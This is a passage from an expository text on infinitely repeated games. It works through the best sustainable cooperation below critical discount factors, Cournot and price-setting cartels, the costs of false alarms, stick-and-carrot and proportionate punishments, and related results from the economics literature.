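The best plan in the running example is now complete. Each player chooses

$$c = \min(1, 2\delta),$$

and the average value for $\delta$ below 1/2 is $2\delta(1-\delta)$. As a share of the first-best payoff, this is $4\delta(1-\delta)$, or equivalently $1 - (1-2\delta)^2$. The players obtain 36% of the first-best payoff at $\delta = 0.10$, 75% at $\delta = 0.25$ and 99% at $\delta = 0.45$. If they could choose only between $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, they would get nothing at any of these discount factors.

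The size of the group doesn't affect these percentages. With $n$ players, the highest sustainable effort, $2\delta(n-1)$, and the first-best effort, $n-1$, are both proportional to $n-1$, so the payoff as a share of the first-best is still $4\delta(1-\delta)$. *Folk theorems in a class of additively separable games* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2018) extends their earlier result on group size to a wider class of games where each player's best action does not depend on the others' actions, and to punishments that last a single period.

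In the Cournot duopoly a firm's best output does depend on its rival's. Suppose each firm produces $q$, somewhere between the joint optimum of 1/4 and the Nash output of 1/3. The best deviation adds

$$G(q) = \frac{(1-q)^2}{4} - q(1-2q) = \frac{(1-3q)^2}{4}$$

to a firm's profit, and the surplus over the Nash profit is

$$S(q) = q(1-2q) - \frac19 = \frac{(1-3q)(6q-1)}{9}.$$

In its chapter on cartels, MIT OpenCourseWare explains that firms too impatient for the joint optimum should choose the lowest output that satisfies the constraint. The chapter leaves the resulting quadratic equation unsolved, but with two firms it is easy, because both sides contain the factor $1-3q$. Dividing it out of $(1-\delta)G(q) \le \delta S(q)$ gives

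$$q \ge \frac{9-5\delta}{3(9-\delta)}.$$

The right side falls from 1/3 at $\delta = 0$ to 1/4 at $\delta = 9/17$. The formula also holds for firms with a constant unit cost if we choose units so that the highest price any buyer would pay exceeds this cost by 1.

At $\delta = 0.25$ each firm produces 0.295 and earns 0.1209, compared with 0.1111 in the Nash equilibrium and 0.125 at the joint optimum. The firms make about 46% of the output cut needed to reach the joint optimum but capture about 71% of the possible profit gain. Buyers lose about half as much as they would under a perfect cartel. As the firms become more patient, output falls and profit rises at the buyers' expense.

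With ten firms, the critical discount factor for the joint optimum is 0.75. At $\delta = 0.5$ they cannot sustain the joint optimum, but they can still capture 75% of the possible gain by producing 0.071 each instead of the Nash output of 0.091. A hundred firms at the same $\delta$ can capture about 15%. Large cartels have trouble cooperating because the share of the gain they can capture rises more slowly with $\delta$, but judging by the critical discount factor alone exaggerates this trouble for cartels of moderate size.

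*A Model as a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Sorouri and Eshaghi Gordji, 2019) studies two partners who choose their efforts and share the proceeds equally. Even selfish partners do some work, because each keeps half of what their own effort produces. Below the critical discount factor, the best effort grim trigger can sustain lies strictly between the Nash effort and the first-best effort. It approaches the Nash effort as $\delta$ falls to 0 and the first-best effort as $\delta$ rises to the critical value.

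If the partners' efforts add up, the best effort is $1 + 2\delta$ times the Nash effort until it reaches twice the Nash effort at $\delta = 1/2$. The partners obtain the same share of the possible gain as the players in the running example, which is 75% at $\delta = 0.25$. If each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, cooperation can be harder to sustain. At the strongest complementarity and lowest effort cost that the model allows, the threshold is 0.57 instead of 1/2, and partners with $\delta = 0.25$ obtain 64% of the possible gain.

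### Why a little patience supports some cooperation

Each level of cooperation $c$ has a critical discount factor, or threshold, of $G(c)/(G(c)+S(c))$, where $S(c)$ is the surplus over the punishment payoff. The best plan is the most cooperative one whose threshold is no higher than the players' $\delta$, without going beyond the first-best. The threshold is $c/2$ for effort $c$ in the running example and $9(1-3q)/(5-3q)$ for output $q$ in the duopoly. Both thresholds rise from zero as cooperation increases, so players with any positive $\delta$ can sustain some cooperation.

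The reason is that each player is already choosing their best action at a Nash equilibrium, so a graph of their payoff against their own action has a flat peak there. A small step of size $x$ away from the peak lowers the player's payoff by an amount proportional to $x^2$ (a *second-order* loss), while the others' steps raise it by an amount proportional to $x$ (a *first-order* gain). For small steps, the gain is much larger than the loss. In the running example, a step one tenth the size gives a tenth of the gain and a hundredth of the loss. The temptation to cheat therefore shrinks faster than the value of the relationship, and even players who care very little about the future can find a step small enough to sustain.

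The lecture notes *Infinitely Repeated Games* state a general version for two players who each choose a number. If payoffs are differentiable at the Nash equilibrium and each player's payoff there changes with the other's action, then Nash reversion sustains some constant plan that gives both players higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium. The second condition matters because small changes from the equilibrium actions bring no first-order benefit if neither player's action affects the other's payoff.

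The peak must also be smooth. In the running example the Nash effort of 0 is at the edge of the allowed range, but the argument still works because the first unit of effort costs almost nothing. Suppose that effort instead costs $kc + c^2/2$, so that each unit costs at least $k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The condition for sustaining a constant effort turns out to be simple in any game where players exchange benefits in this way. The cost of effort today must not exceed $\delta$ times the benefit received from the other player. Here this means $kc + c^2/2 \le \delta c$, or

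$$c \le 2(\delta - k).$$

When $k = 0.1$, the players can cooperate only if $\delta$ exceeds 0.1, and they reach the first-best effort of 0.9 at $\delta = 0.55$.

*Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori, 2019) obtains a sharper version of this result for a game played only once. Two players prepare their actions before a deadline, and each sees what the other has prepared. At random moments both can revise, and only the actions in place at the deadline count. If either player deviates from the agreed plan, both switch to the Nash action at every later opportunity. Another chance to retaliate becomes less likely as the deadline approaches, so the players need a form of cooperation that holds even when that chance is close to zero.

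Whether the players have a plan that sustains cooperation depends on the marginal cost of effort at the Nash equilibrium. If it is zero and rising, cooperation is possible. If it is positive and the marginal benefit is finite, no plan of this kind works, however much time the players have. In a repeated game, the same positive marginal cost only means that players must be sufficiently patient.

When the benefit is proportional to effort and the cost is proportional to its square, the players' best plan in the revision game is to keep effort at the first-best level until the final phase and then lower it steadily to 0 at the deadline. Their expected payoff is 74% of the first-best payoff if they start early enough.

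Players whose patience runs out provide another test of the argument. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, report a result that Bernheim and Dasgupta published in 1995. The probability that the relationship continues falls over time and approaches zero, although the game has no fixed last period. If the stage game has finitely many actions and a single Nash equilibrium, then cooperation unravels. Eventually the future is worth less than the smallest possible gain from cheating, so from some date on everybody plays the Nash equilibrium, and the same holds for every earlier period. With continuous actions and smooth payoffs, cooperation survives if the continuation probabilities $\delta_t$ fall slowly enough, in the sense that

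$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \ln \delta_t > -\infty.$$

The running example shows where the powers of 2 come from. Suppose the players always choose the highest effort they can sustain, so that the constraint holds with equality in every period. The cost of effort tomorrow, $c_{t+1}^2/2$, then exactly equals the value of everything that comes after tomorrow. Adding tomorrow's own payoff, $c_{t+1} - c_{t+1}^2/2$, gives a total of $c_{t+1}$ from tomorrow on. (This is a plain sum, without the factor $1-\delta$.) Today's constraint is therefore $c_t^2/2 = \delta_{t+1}c_{t+1}$, or

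$$c_t = \sqrt{2\delta_{t+1}c_{t+1}}.$$

We take another square root for each period we work backward, so a low continuation probability $t$ periods ahead affects today's effort only through its $2^t$-th root. If the continuation probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the players can sustain efforts equal to those probabilities. Their first-period payoff is then three quarters of the first-best payoff, even though the relationship is almost certain to end within a few periods. If each probability is instead the square of the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on), the sum diverges and the players cannot cooperate at all.

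### Why falling slightly short costs little

Near the first-best, the sizes of the two effects are reversed. The joint payoff is at its peak there, so a small reduction in cooperation lowers it by only a second-order amount. The same reduction lowers the deviation gain by a first-order amount, because a player gains less by cheating when cooperation is lower. In the running example, reducing effort from 1 to 0.9 lowers each player's payoff by 1%, from 0.5 to 0.495. It lowers the deviation gain by 19%, from 0.5 to 0.405, and the required $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.45.

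Players who just miss the threshold therefore lose very little. In the running example, if $\delta$ is a fraction $s$ below the critical value of 1/2, players lose a fraction $s^2$ of the first-best payoff. They lose 1% if the shortfall is 10% and 25% if it is 50%. Similarly, the duopoly firms still obtain 99.7% of the possible profit gain at $\delta = 0.5$, just below their threshold of about 0.53.

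This qualifies Bruttel's point that standard theory has no degrees of cartel stability. That point holds for a fixed plan, but firms that can adjust their outputs will respond to a small fall in $\delta$ below 9/17 by producing slightly more. The cartel continues at a slightly lower price, and an observer might not notice any change. Below the critical discount factor, the best plan falls short of the first-best, but in smooth games cooperation does not collapse there.

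### Linear payoffs

The curve looks different when the first small step is already costly. Suppose two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses a degree of cooperation $p$ between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator loses 0.5. At intermediate values the payoff is the average that would result if the players cooperated with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$:

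$$2p_ip_j - 0.5\,p_i(1-p_j) + 3(1-p_i)p_j.$$

This linear case comes from Haag and Lagunoff (2002), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*.

If both players choose $p$, each earns $2.5p - 0.5p^2$. The best deviation is to stop cooperating altogether, which pays $3p$, so the deviation gain is $0.5p + 0.5p^2$. Near $p = 0$ the gain from cheating is about a fifth of the surplus, and it remains a fifth however small $p$ is. A fifth is too much for very impatient players. With Nash reversion as the punishment, the constraint is

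$$p \le 6\delta - 1.$$

There is no cooperation below $\delta = 1/6$ and full cooperation from $\delta = 1/3$. In general, cooperation begins when $\delta$ equals the cooperator's loss divided by the temptation payoff, here 0.5/3, and is complete when $\delta$ equals the extra gain from defecting divided by the temptation payoff, here (3 − 2)/3. The curve also slopes upward at its upper end, because the joint payoff is still rising when $p$ reaches its limit of 1. Players with $\delta = 0.3$, 10% below the threshold for full cooperation, lose 16% of the full payoff, compared with 1% for the same percentage shortfall in the running example.

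Whether the best plan can involve partial cooperation depends on how much a cooperator loses against a defector. If the loss is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the threshold for a degree of cooperation $p$ is $(3-p)/6$, which falls as $p$ rises. Players need a $\delta$ of about 0.42 to sustain $p = 0.5$ but only 0.33 to sustain $p = 1$. Partial cooperation exposes both players to the large loss but gives them little of the benefit, so under the best plan they cooperate either fully or not at all. Haag and Lagunoff exclude this case by assuming that the temptation payoff exceeds the sum of the reward and the loss.

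The prisoner's dilemma from the LSE notes is a borderline case. Measured from the payoff to mutual defection, the reward is 1, the temptation is 2 and the loss is 1. Every degree of cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least 1/2, so allowing partial cooperation doesn't help the players.

### Price competition

Two firms that sell identical goods and compete on price are in the same position, since every price up to the monopoly price has a threshold of 1/2. The flatness argument doesn't apply because the deviation payoff jumps when a firm undercuts its rival. Prices above the monopoly price have higher thresholds, since the best deviation is to drop to the monopoly price. With demand $1 - p$ and no costs, a price of 0.7 requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.58.

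The iteration shows how this case differs from the running example. With the same demand, each firm earns 0.125 if both charge the monopoly price of 0.5. At $\delta = 0.4$, a future worth $v$ to each firm supports a current profit of at most $\tfrac{0.4}{0.6}v$, or two thirds of $v$. Repeating this step lowers the bound from 0.125 to 0.083, 0.056 and 0.037, and it converges to zero. At $\delta = 0.5$ the factor is 1, so the bound stays at 0.125.

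The table gives the share of the possible gain over the Nash payoff that the best symmetric plan achieves in each game, with Nash reversion as the punishment.

| $\delta$ | Running example | Cournot duopoly | Linear prisoner's dilemma (loss 0.5) | Price competition, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 64% | 60% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 71% | 56% | 0% |
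| 0.30 | 84% | 80% | 84% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 96% | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

Sellers' goods are rarely identical, and a small difference between them makes payoffs smooth again. Kamada and Kandori use a standard model in which buyers are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with one firm at each end. A buyer values the good at $v$ and pays the price plus a travel cost of $\tau$ per unit of distance, which represents how much buyers dislike getting the product they like less. In the Nash equilibrium both firms charge $\tau$, while joint profit is highest at a price of $v - \tau/2$. In the revision game, firms can sustain a price above the Nash level if and only if $\tau$ is positive. In the repeated game they can do so at any $\tau$, including zero, if they are patient enough.

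In this model a small price cut attracts only a few extra buyers. For collusive prices $p$ up to $3\tau$, the deviation gain is $(p-\tau)^2/(8\tau)$ and the surplus is $(p-\tau)/2$. The gain is second-order, as in the Cournot game, so some collusion is possible at every positive $\delta$. The highest sustainable price under Nash reversion is

$$p = \tau\,\frac{1+3\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\text{for } \delta \le \tfrac13, \qquad p = \tau\,\frac{2-3\delta}{1-2\delta} \quad\text{for } \tfrac13 < \delta < \tfrac12,$$

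up to the joint optimum. The second formula applies when the collusive price is so high that a deviator prefers to take the entire market.

How much collusion this permits depends on $\tau$. Suppose $v = 10$. If $\tau = 1$, the Nash price is 1 and the joint optimum is 9.5, and firms with $\delta = 0.45$ can sustain a price of 6.5, which is 65% of the possible gain. If $\tau = 0.1$, firms with the same $\delta$ can sustain a price of only 0.65, or about 6% of the possible gain. They need a $\delta$ of 0.497 to reach the joint optimum of 9.95. When goods are nearly identical, firms can sustain some collusion at every positive discount factor, but almost all of the gain becomes sustainable only as $\delta$ rises through a narrow range just below 1/2.

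## How the form of punishment changes what can be sustained

Under Nash reversion, one deviation ends cooperation permanently. Players can instead return to the plan after a few periods, or hold a deviator to a lower payoff than in the Nash equilibrium. Either choice changes the retaliation loss and therefore the most cooperative plan that satisfies the incentive constraint.

### Retaliation that ends

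Suppose the players in the running example answer any deviation by choosing 0 for $k$ periods and then resume the plan. The threat is credible because 0 is each player's best action during those periods, and nothing they do can shorten or lengthen the retaliation. A player who cheats saves $c^2/2$ now and loses $c - c^2/2$ in each of the next $k$ periods. Let $R = \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^k$, which is today's value of receiving 1 in each of those periods. The constraint is $c^2/2 \le R\,(c - c^2/2)$, or

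$$c \le \frac{2R}{1+R},$$

and the best plan sets $c$ at this bound or at 1, whichever is lower. As $k$ grows, $R$ approaches $\delta/(1-\delta)$ and the bound approaches the $2\delta$ of grim trigger.

Full cooperation, $c = 1$, requires $R \ge 1$. One period of retaliation gives $R = \delta$, which is below 1 however patient the players are, so it cannot support full cooperation. Two periods support it when $\delta$ is at least about 0.62, the positive solution to $\delta + \delta^2 = 1$. Three periods require a $\delta$ of about 0.54, and grim trigger requires 0.5. The table gives the best plan's payoff as a share of the first-best payoff.

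| $\delta$ | One period | Two periods | Three periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 89% | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Impatient players hardly care what happens after the second or third period, so threatening a longer punishment adds little. Patient players do care about later periods, but the threat of a short punishment already brings them close to the first-best, where falling slightly short barely lowers their payoffs.

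The duopoly needs somewhat longer punishments. At the joint optimum, a firm gains 0.0156 by deviating and loses 0.0139 in each period of Nash play, so a one-period punishment is again too short at every $\delta$. Two periods are enough when $\delta$ is at least about 0.67, and three when it is at least about 0.58, compared with 0.53 for permanent reversion.

### What false alarms cost

If everyone sees every action correctly, retaliation never happens on the path and its length costs nothing. Mistakes change this. Suppose that the players choose $c = 1$ with $\delta = 0.8$, and that in each period of cooperation there is a 5% chance that both wrongly conclude that somebody has cheated. They always notice real cheating. The average value $V$ of being in the cooperative phase then satisfies

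$$V = (1-\delta)\tfrac12 + \delta\,(0.95\,V + 0.05\,v^P),$$

where $v^P$ is the value of entering the retaliation phase. Under grim trigger $v^P = 0$, and $V$ is about 0.417. Under two-period retaliation $v^P = \delta^2 V$, and $V$ is about 0.466. Without alarms both would give 0.5, so the false alarms cost 17% of the payoff under grim trigger and 7% under the shorter threat.

The gap between grim trigger and two-period retaliation widens as players become more patient. Under grim trigger, cooperation lasts 20 periods on average, and the players get nothing afterwards. At $\delta = 0.99$, most of the value lies beyond that point, so grim trigger yields only 0.084, compared with 0.455 for two-period retaliation.

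Two periods are in fact more than the players need. Because a player who follows the plan also faces a 5% risk of retaliation, cheating raises that risk by only 95 percentage points. The incentive constraint becomes

$$(1-\delta)\,G(c) \le 0.95\,\delta\,(V - v^P).$$

At $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.8$, deterring cheating requires a loss $V - v^P$ of about 0.132, and two periods of retaliation impose a loss of 0.168. One period imposes too small a loss to sustain $c = 1$, but it can sustain $c \approx 0.84$. The one-period plan is worth 0.469, slightly more than full cooperation under the two-period threat.

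The players can do better still by making the constraint hold with equality. Substituting it into the equation for $V$ gives

$$V = c - \frac{c^2}{2} - \frac{0.05}{0.95}\cdot\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

The last term is the loss from false alarms, which rises with the deviation gain because deterring a larger gain requires heavier retaliation. $V$ reaches its maximum of 0.475 at $c = 0.95$, slightly below the first-best level, and no symmetric plan can be worth more. To reach this value at $\delta = 0.8$, the players use a shared random draw to set the length of each retaliation, which is two periods with a probability of about 0.31 and one period otherwise.

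### The harshest credible punishment

Forgiveness reduces the losses from mistakes, but it cannot lower the minimum discount factor needed to sustain a plan. Only a larger retaliation loss can do that. A larger loss is possible in the duopoly because Nash reversion still gives a deviator 1/9 per period, above the minmax payoff of 0.

The harshest credible punishment gives a player the lowest value that the player receives in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the optimal penal code that Abreu described in 1988, any deviation by a player, even from that player's own punishment, starts or restarts the player's worst equilibrium path.

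This restart limits how harsh a punishment can be. Let $w$ be its value to the punished player, and let $d$ be the most that this player could earn in its first period by choosing the best reply. A player who complies gets $w$. One who takes the best reply gets $d$ once and then faces the same punishment from the start. Compliance therefore requires $w \ge (1-\delta)d + \delta w$, which simplifies to

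$$w \ge d.$$

To lower $w$, the other players must choose actions against which even the best reply earns little. If compliance in the first period pays less than $d$, then it also pays less than $w$, so the later part of the punishment must be worth more than $w$. The player accepts the low first-period payoff because later payoffs are higher.

Ray illustrates this with an example from Abreu in which two firms each choose low, medium or high output. If both choose low, each earns 10. A firm that switches to medium while the other stays at low earns 15. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose medium and each earns 7. Nash reversion therefore sustains low output when $\delta \geq 5/8$.

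A harsher punishment can sustain cooperation at lower discount factors. After any deviation, both firms choose high output for one period, in which they each lose 15, and then return to low output. A firm that deviates during the punishment earns at most 0 that period and restarts the punishment, so firms will carry it out only if its average discounted payoff is at least 0. This requires $-15(1-\delta) + 10\delta \ge 0$, or $\delta \ge 3/5$.

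The firms can go further by punishing only the deviator. The deviator first chooses medium output against the other firm's high output and loses 4, then chooses low against medium forever and earns 3 per period. The punishment is credible if $-4(1-\delta) + 3\delta \ge 0$, or $\delta \ge 4/7$. The other firm is willing to carry it out, since it earns 5 in the first period and 15 in every later period.

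### The stick and the carrot

Firms limited to three output levels have little choice about how harsh a punishment to impose, but firms that can choose any quantity can adjust it precisely. This leads to a simple form for the harshest symmetric punishment. Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* shows that in oligopoly it is a *stick-and-carrot* punishment, in which firms produce very high output for one period and then return to the best sustainable plan.

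To see why, suppose that some other symmetric punishment has the lowest value $w$. We can replace its later periods with the best sustainable plan, which is worth at least as much, and raise first-period output until the fall in profit there brings the total back to $w$. Higher output by the others lowers the profit from a best reply, so $d$ falls and the condition $w \ge d$ still holds. The new punishment is therefore credible and as harsh as the old one. The argument requires that firms can lower first-period profit as far as necessary, which depends on costs and on how the price behaves when output is very large.

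With this punishment, the best plan and the harshest threat are found by solving a single problem. *A note on Abreu (1986)* quotes passages explaining that the carrot is the most collusive output the punishment itself can sustain.

Let $q$ be each firm's output under the plan and $\hat q$ its output in the punishment period, with $\pi(\cdot)$ for the profit when both firms produce the same amount. A deviation from the plan brings one period of $\pi(\hat q)$ in place of $\pi(q)$, after which everything returns to normal. Nobody deviates from the carrot if

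$$G(q) \le \delta\,[\pi(q) - \pi(\hat q)].$$

A firm that refuses to take part in the punishment faces it again next period instead of the plan. Nobody deviates from the stick if

$$G(\hat q) \le \delta\,[\pi(q) - \pi(\hat q)].$$

The constraints have the same right side. A larger $\hat q$ relaxes the constraint on the carrot, but eventually it also raises the gain from deviating from the stick.

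Suppose that in the duopoly with a unit cost of 0.01, the price cannot fall below zero. At the joint optimum each firm earns 0.1225, and a deviator earns 0.1378, so the deviation gain is 0.0153. With Nash reversion the discount factor threshold is 9/17, as before. If both firms instead respond to a deviation by producing about 1.53 each, more than six times their output at the joint optimum, the price drops to zero and each firm loses its production cost of 0.0153. A firm's best deviation from this punishment is to produce nothing, which saves it 0.0153, because its rival's output alone keeps the price at zero.

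The gain from cheating on the plan and the gain from skipping the stick are therefore both 0.0153. Profit is higher in the carrot than in the stick by 0.1225 + 0.0153 = 0.1378, and a ninth of this difference is 0.0153. Both constraints thus hold with equality at $\delta = 1/9$, and the threshold for sustaining the joint optimum falls from 9/17 to 1/9.

At this threshold the punishment is worth exactly zero, the minmax payoff, so no other punishment can be harsher. The threat to produce 1 forever, which neither firm would carry out, gave the same threshold of 1/9, so requiring threats to be credible does not raise the threshold here. More generally, *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which credible and non-credible threats support the same payoffs for every $\delta$ above some cutoff less than 1.

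The small unit cost matters because it allows firms to lose money. If production were free, profit could never fall below zero, and a single period at a zero price followed by a return to the joint optimum would be worth $\delta/8$ to a firm instead of 0. The threshold discount factor would be 1/8, slightly higher than 1/9. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter on cartels covers both cases.

Firms with $\delta$ below 1/9 cannot reach the joint optimum with any punishment, but they can still collude partly. If a deviator's value falls to zero, the constraint on the plan is $\pi(q) \ge (1-\delta)[\pi(q) + G(q)]$. In units where the highest price exceeds unit cost by 1, the lowest sustainable output is

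$$q = \frac{1-\sqrt\delta}{3-\sqrt\delta}.$$

With a unit cost of 0.01, firms can make the stick harsh enough to take away a deviator's whole future profit for discount factors as low as $\delta \approx 0.075$. At $\delta = 0.08$ they obtain 97% of the possible gain over the Nash profit, compared with 27% under Nash reversion. The difference is large because under Nash reversion a deviating firm loses only its gain from collusion, which is small when firms collude only a little. Under the harsher threat it can also lose the profit it would earn without any collusion.

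The firms can also spread the punishment over several periods. In the price war that MIT OpenCourseWare describes, each of the two firms produces 1 for $T$ periods, and any deviation restarts the war. The temptation to quit is strongest on the first day, when the return to profit is furthest away, so only that day's constraint matters. With the joint optimum as the carrot and a unit cost of 0.01, it is

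$$-(1-\delta^T)\,0.01 + \delta^T\,0.1225 \ge 0.$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ the longest credible war lasts three periods, and at $\delta = 0.8$ it lasts eleven. If firms choose the number of periods and the losses in each so that the war is worth zero, they reach the same limit as with one severe period. However, they might not go through with such a war, since both would prefer to skip it.

### Where the minmax payoff gets in the way

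None of this lowers the threshold in the running example, where grim trigger already leaves a deviator with the minmax payoff. Ray makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma and about price competition between firms that sell identical goods. In these games, Nash reversion can sustain any path that some equilibrium can sustain.

Flooding the market has no counterpart in the running example, because high effort helps the other player. If both had to choose $c = 3$ as a punishment, each would lose 1.5, but a player who chose 0 instead would earn 3. The condition $w \ge d$ would then require the punishment to be worth at least 3, which is impossible.

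Harsher treatment of the deviator alone can still shorten the retaliation. Suppose that after a deviation from $c = 1$ the deviator must contribute $x$ for one period while the other player contributes nothing, and then both return to the plan. If the deviator refuses, the demand stands for another period. Compared with cooperation, the deviator loses $1/2 + x^2/2$ in the punishment period, so cheating on the plan doesn't pay if

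$$\tfrac12 \le \delta\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\right).$$

A contribution of 0.5 from the deviator is enough to deter deviation at $\delta = 0.8$, while a contribution of 1 is needed at $\delta = 0.5$. In both cases the deviator prefers to contribute rather than face the same demand again. One period of this punishment deters deviation as well as permanent retaliation does, which one period of mutual inaction could never do, but the threshold for $\delta$ remains at 1/2.

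In other games the minmax payoff lies below the Nash payoff, but symmetric punishments still cannot reach the minmax payoff. Lambertini and Sasaki (1998), in *Optimal Punishments in Linear Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation*, study two firms whose prices are $p_i = 1 - q_i - \gamma q_j$. The goods are identical when $\gamma = 1$, unrelated when $\gamma = 0$, and complements when $\gamma$ is negative. The paper measures prices net of unit cost and allows them to fall below zero without limit.

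When firms sell identical goods and choose quantities, the best one-period stick has each firm produce 5/12, and the joint optimum can be sustained if the discount factor is at least 9/32, or about 0.28. This threshold is well below the 9/17 required under Nash reversion but well above the 1/9 that would suffice if punishment could hold firms to their minmax payoff. The punishment gives each firm an average discounted payoff of 0.085, compared with 0.111 in the Nash equilibrium and a minmax payoff of 0.

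The punishment stops there because flooding the market is now very expensive. To leave a rival with no profitable reply, a firm must produce at least 1. If both do so, the price is −1 and each loses 1, which is eight times the collusive profit. They would accept this loss only if $\delta$ were at least 8/9. In the earlier example the price could not fall below zero, so flooding the market cost each firm only about 0.015. The severity of a credible punishment therefore depends on profits at output levels that no firm would choose in normal times.

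Lambertini and Sasaki treat 9/32 as the lowest threshold any punishment can give, but this claim is reliable only for symmetric punishments. *A note on Abreu (1986)* points out that a symmetric punishment that leaves firms more than their minmax payoff is not the harshest available. Asymmetric punishments can be worse for the deviator, as in Ray's example with three outputs, though Abreu found their structure complicated.

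If the firms set prices instead, Lambertini and Sasaki find that a symmetric punishment brings a deviator down to the minmax payoff only when the goods are identical. In that case, a punishment harsher than Nash reversion doesn't lower the threshold from 1/2, because the Nash profit is already zero. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the symmetric punishment leaves the deviator above the minmax payoff but still lowers the threshold from 9/17 under Nash reversion to 9/32.

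When goods are complements, cooperating firms produce more than in the Nash equilibrium, so a deviator cuts output and the others punish by producing little. Output cannot go below zero, which limits the punishment. When $\gamma$ is below about −0.83, the gain from one deviation exceeds one period's collusive profit, so a single period of zero output cannot deter deviation at any $\delta$. The firms then need a longer punishment or a less cooperative target. At $\gamma = -0.9$, for example, permanent Nash reversion still sustains the joint optimum when $\delta$ is at least about 0.75.

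### Punishments in proportion to the deviation

All the punishments so far are as harsh for small deviations as for large ones. This does no harm if no one ever makes a mistake. But with continuous actions, players can make small mistakes or slightly misunderstand each other, and a threat to punish these as betrayal is hard to believe.

*An Extension of the "Folk Theorem" with Continuous Reaction Functions* (Friedman and Samuelson, 1991) shows that players can punish deviations in proportion to the gain and still support almost any payoffs above the minmax level. The players' strategies track a degree of cooperation between 0 and 1. At 1 the players follow the plan, and at 0 they hold the deviator to the minmax payoff. A deviation that earns a fraction $z$ of the largest possible gain lowers the degree of cooperation by $z$, with a minimum of 0. As long as nobody deviates, the gap to full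 cooperation shrinks by a fixed proportion each period. The strategies also track each player's share of the blame.

In Friedman and Samuelson's proof, a small deviation brings a small gain and a small loss, both proportional to $z$, so $z$ cancels when the two are compared. The remaining factor in the loss grows without limit as players become more patient and recovery becomes slower. The construction therefore guarantees an equilibrium only when $\delta$ is high enough, and it gives no estimate of what players can sustain at a moderate $\delta$.

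It also requires either that the players can coordinate on a shared random draw or that the game satisfies strong conditions. Friedman and Samuelson note that one simple set of these conditions excludes even the Cournot duopoly with linear demand and constant unit cost. They also say that continuous responses are more plausible in some circumstances and trigger strategies in others.

Kamihigashi and Furusawa (2007), in *Global Dynamics in Infinitely Repeated Games with Additively Separable Continuous Payoffs*, obtain sharper results at given discount factors by restricting the game. Each player's payoff must be a function of their own action plus a function of the other's action. Each player's choice then depends only on what the other did in the previous period. The running example has this form, and the strategy is easy to derive. To support a plan $c$, a player who saw the other contribute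 $x \le c$ contributes

$$f(x) = c - \frac{c^2 - x^2}{2\delta}$$

in the next period, and answers anything above $c$ with $c$. A player who gives $x$ instead of $c$ saves $(c^2 - x^2)/2$ today and receives $(c^2-x^2)/(2\delta)$ less tomorrow. Discounted by $\delta$, the loss is exactly as large as the saving. The player is indifferent between cheating a little, cheating a lot and not cheating at all, so this is the mildest retaliation that still works.

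The response to $x = 0$ must not be negative, which requires $c \le 2\delta$. Grim trigger has the same limit, so in this game players can sustain as much cooperation when the punishment fits the deviation.

They may give up stability, however. Near the plan, if one player's contribution falls short of $c$, the other's response falls short by about $c/\delta$ times as much. If $c$ is larger than $\delta$, each shortfall is therefore larger than the one before. With $\delta = 0.8$ and $c = 1$, a contribution of 0.9 draws a response of 0.88, which draws 0.86, and so on towards 0.6. (Each player responds to the other's previous action, so in each period one player makes a reduced contribution and the other still contributes 1.) If $c$ is at most $\delta$, cooperation recovers. The most cooperative plan that recovers from a slip is therefore $c = \delta$, which yields 96% of the first-best payoff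 at $\delta = 0.8$.

Kamihigashi and Furusawa find both patterns in a duopoly where firms set prices and owners care about the logarithm of profit, which makes payoffs separable. Firms respond to a price cut but do not follow a price rise. In some equilibria, a small cut sets off a price war that starts slowly and ends at noncollusive prices. In the efficient equilibria, the rival matches only part of the cut, and prices climb back. Without separability, the approach can fail. They cite 1986 work by Stanford and Robson showing that in certain duopolies the only equilibrium of this type is trivial.

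### When the size of the deviation has to matter

In Abreu's framework, proportionate punishment supports no path that a single punishment per player could not. This result relies on players acting simultaneously within each period, as they do in the running example and the duopoly. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that it fails when players move one after another, because later movers can react to a deviation before the period ends. If reacting hurts them, they need a reward that depends on how much they gave up.

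In one example with three players, the first can either cooperate, which gives the other two a total of 20 per period, or offer them bribes that add up to 10. A bribe succeeds if either of them accepts, so both must refuse to deter bribery. If the reward for refusing doesn't depend on the offers, the best they can do is split the 20 equally in later periods. Either one might be offered the entire 10, so refusal requires $\delta \ge 1/2$. If the player who refused the larger bribe gets the larger share afterwards, the future total of 20 per period only has to outweigh the total bribe of 10, so $\delta \ge 1/3$ is enough.

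The other main example involves a continuous choice. In each period, two partners can each invest 1 in a project that yields 3. After both have invested, the first offers the second a share $x$, and if the second refuses, the yield is lost. If they played only once, the first would offer almost nothing, so neither would invest. Suppose $\delta = 0.6$ and any offer below the agreed share ends all future investment. The first partner's best deviation is to offer almost nothing and keep nearly the whole 3 once, and the largest share the second can secure is 1.2.

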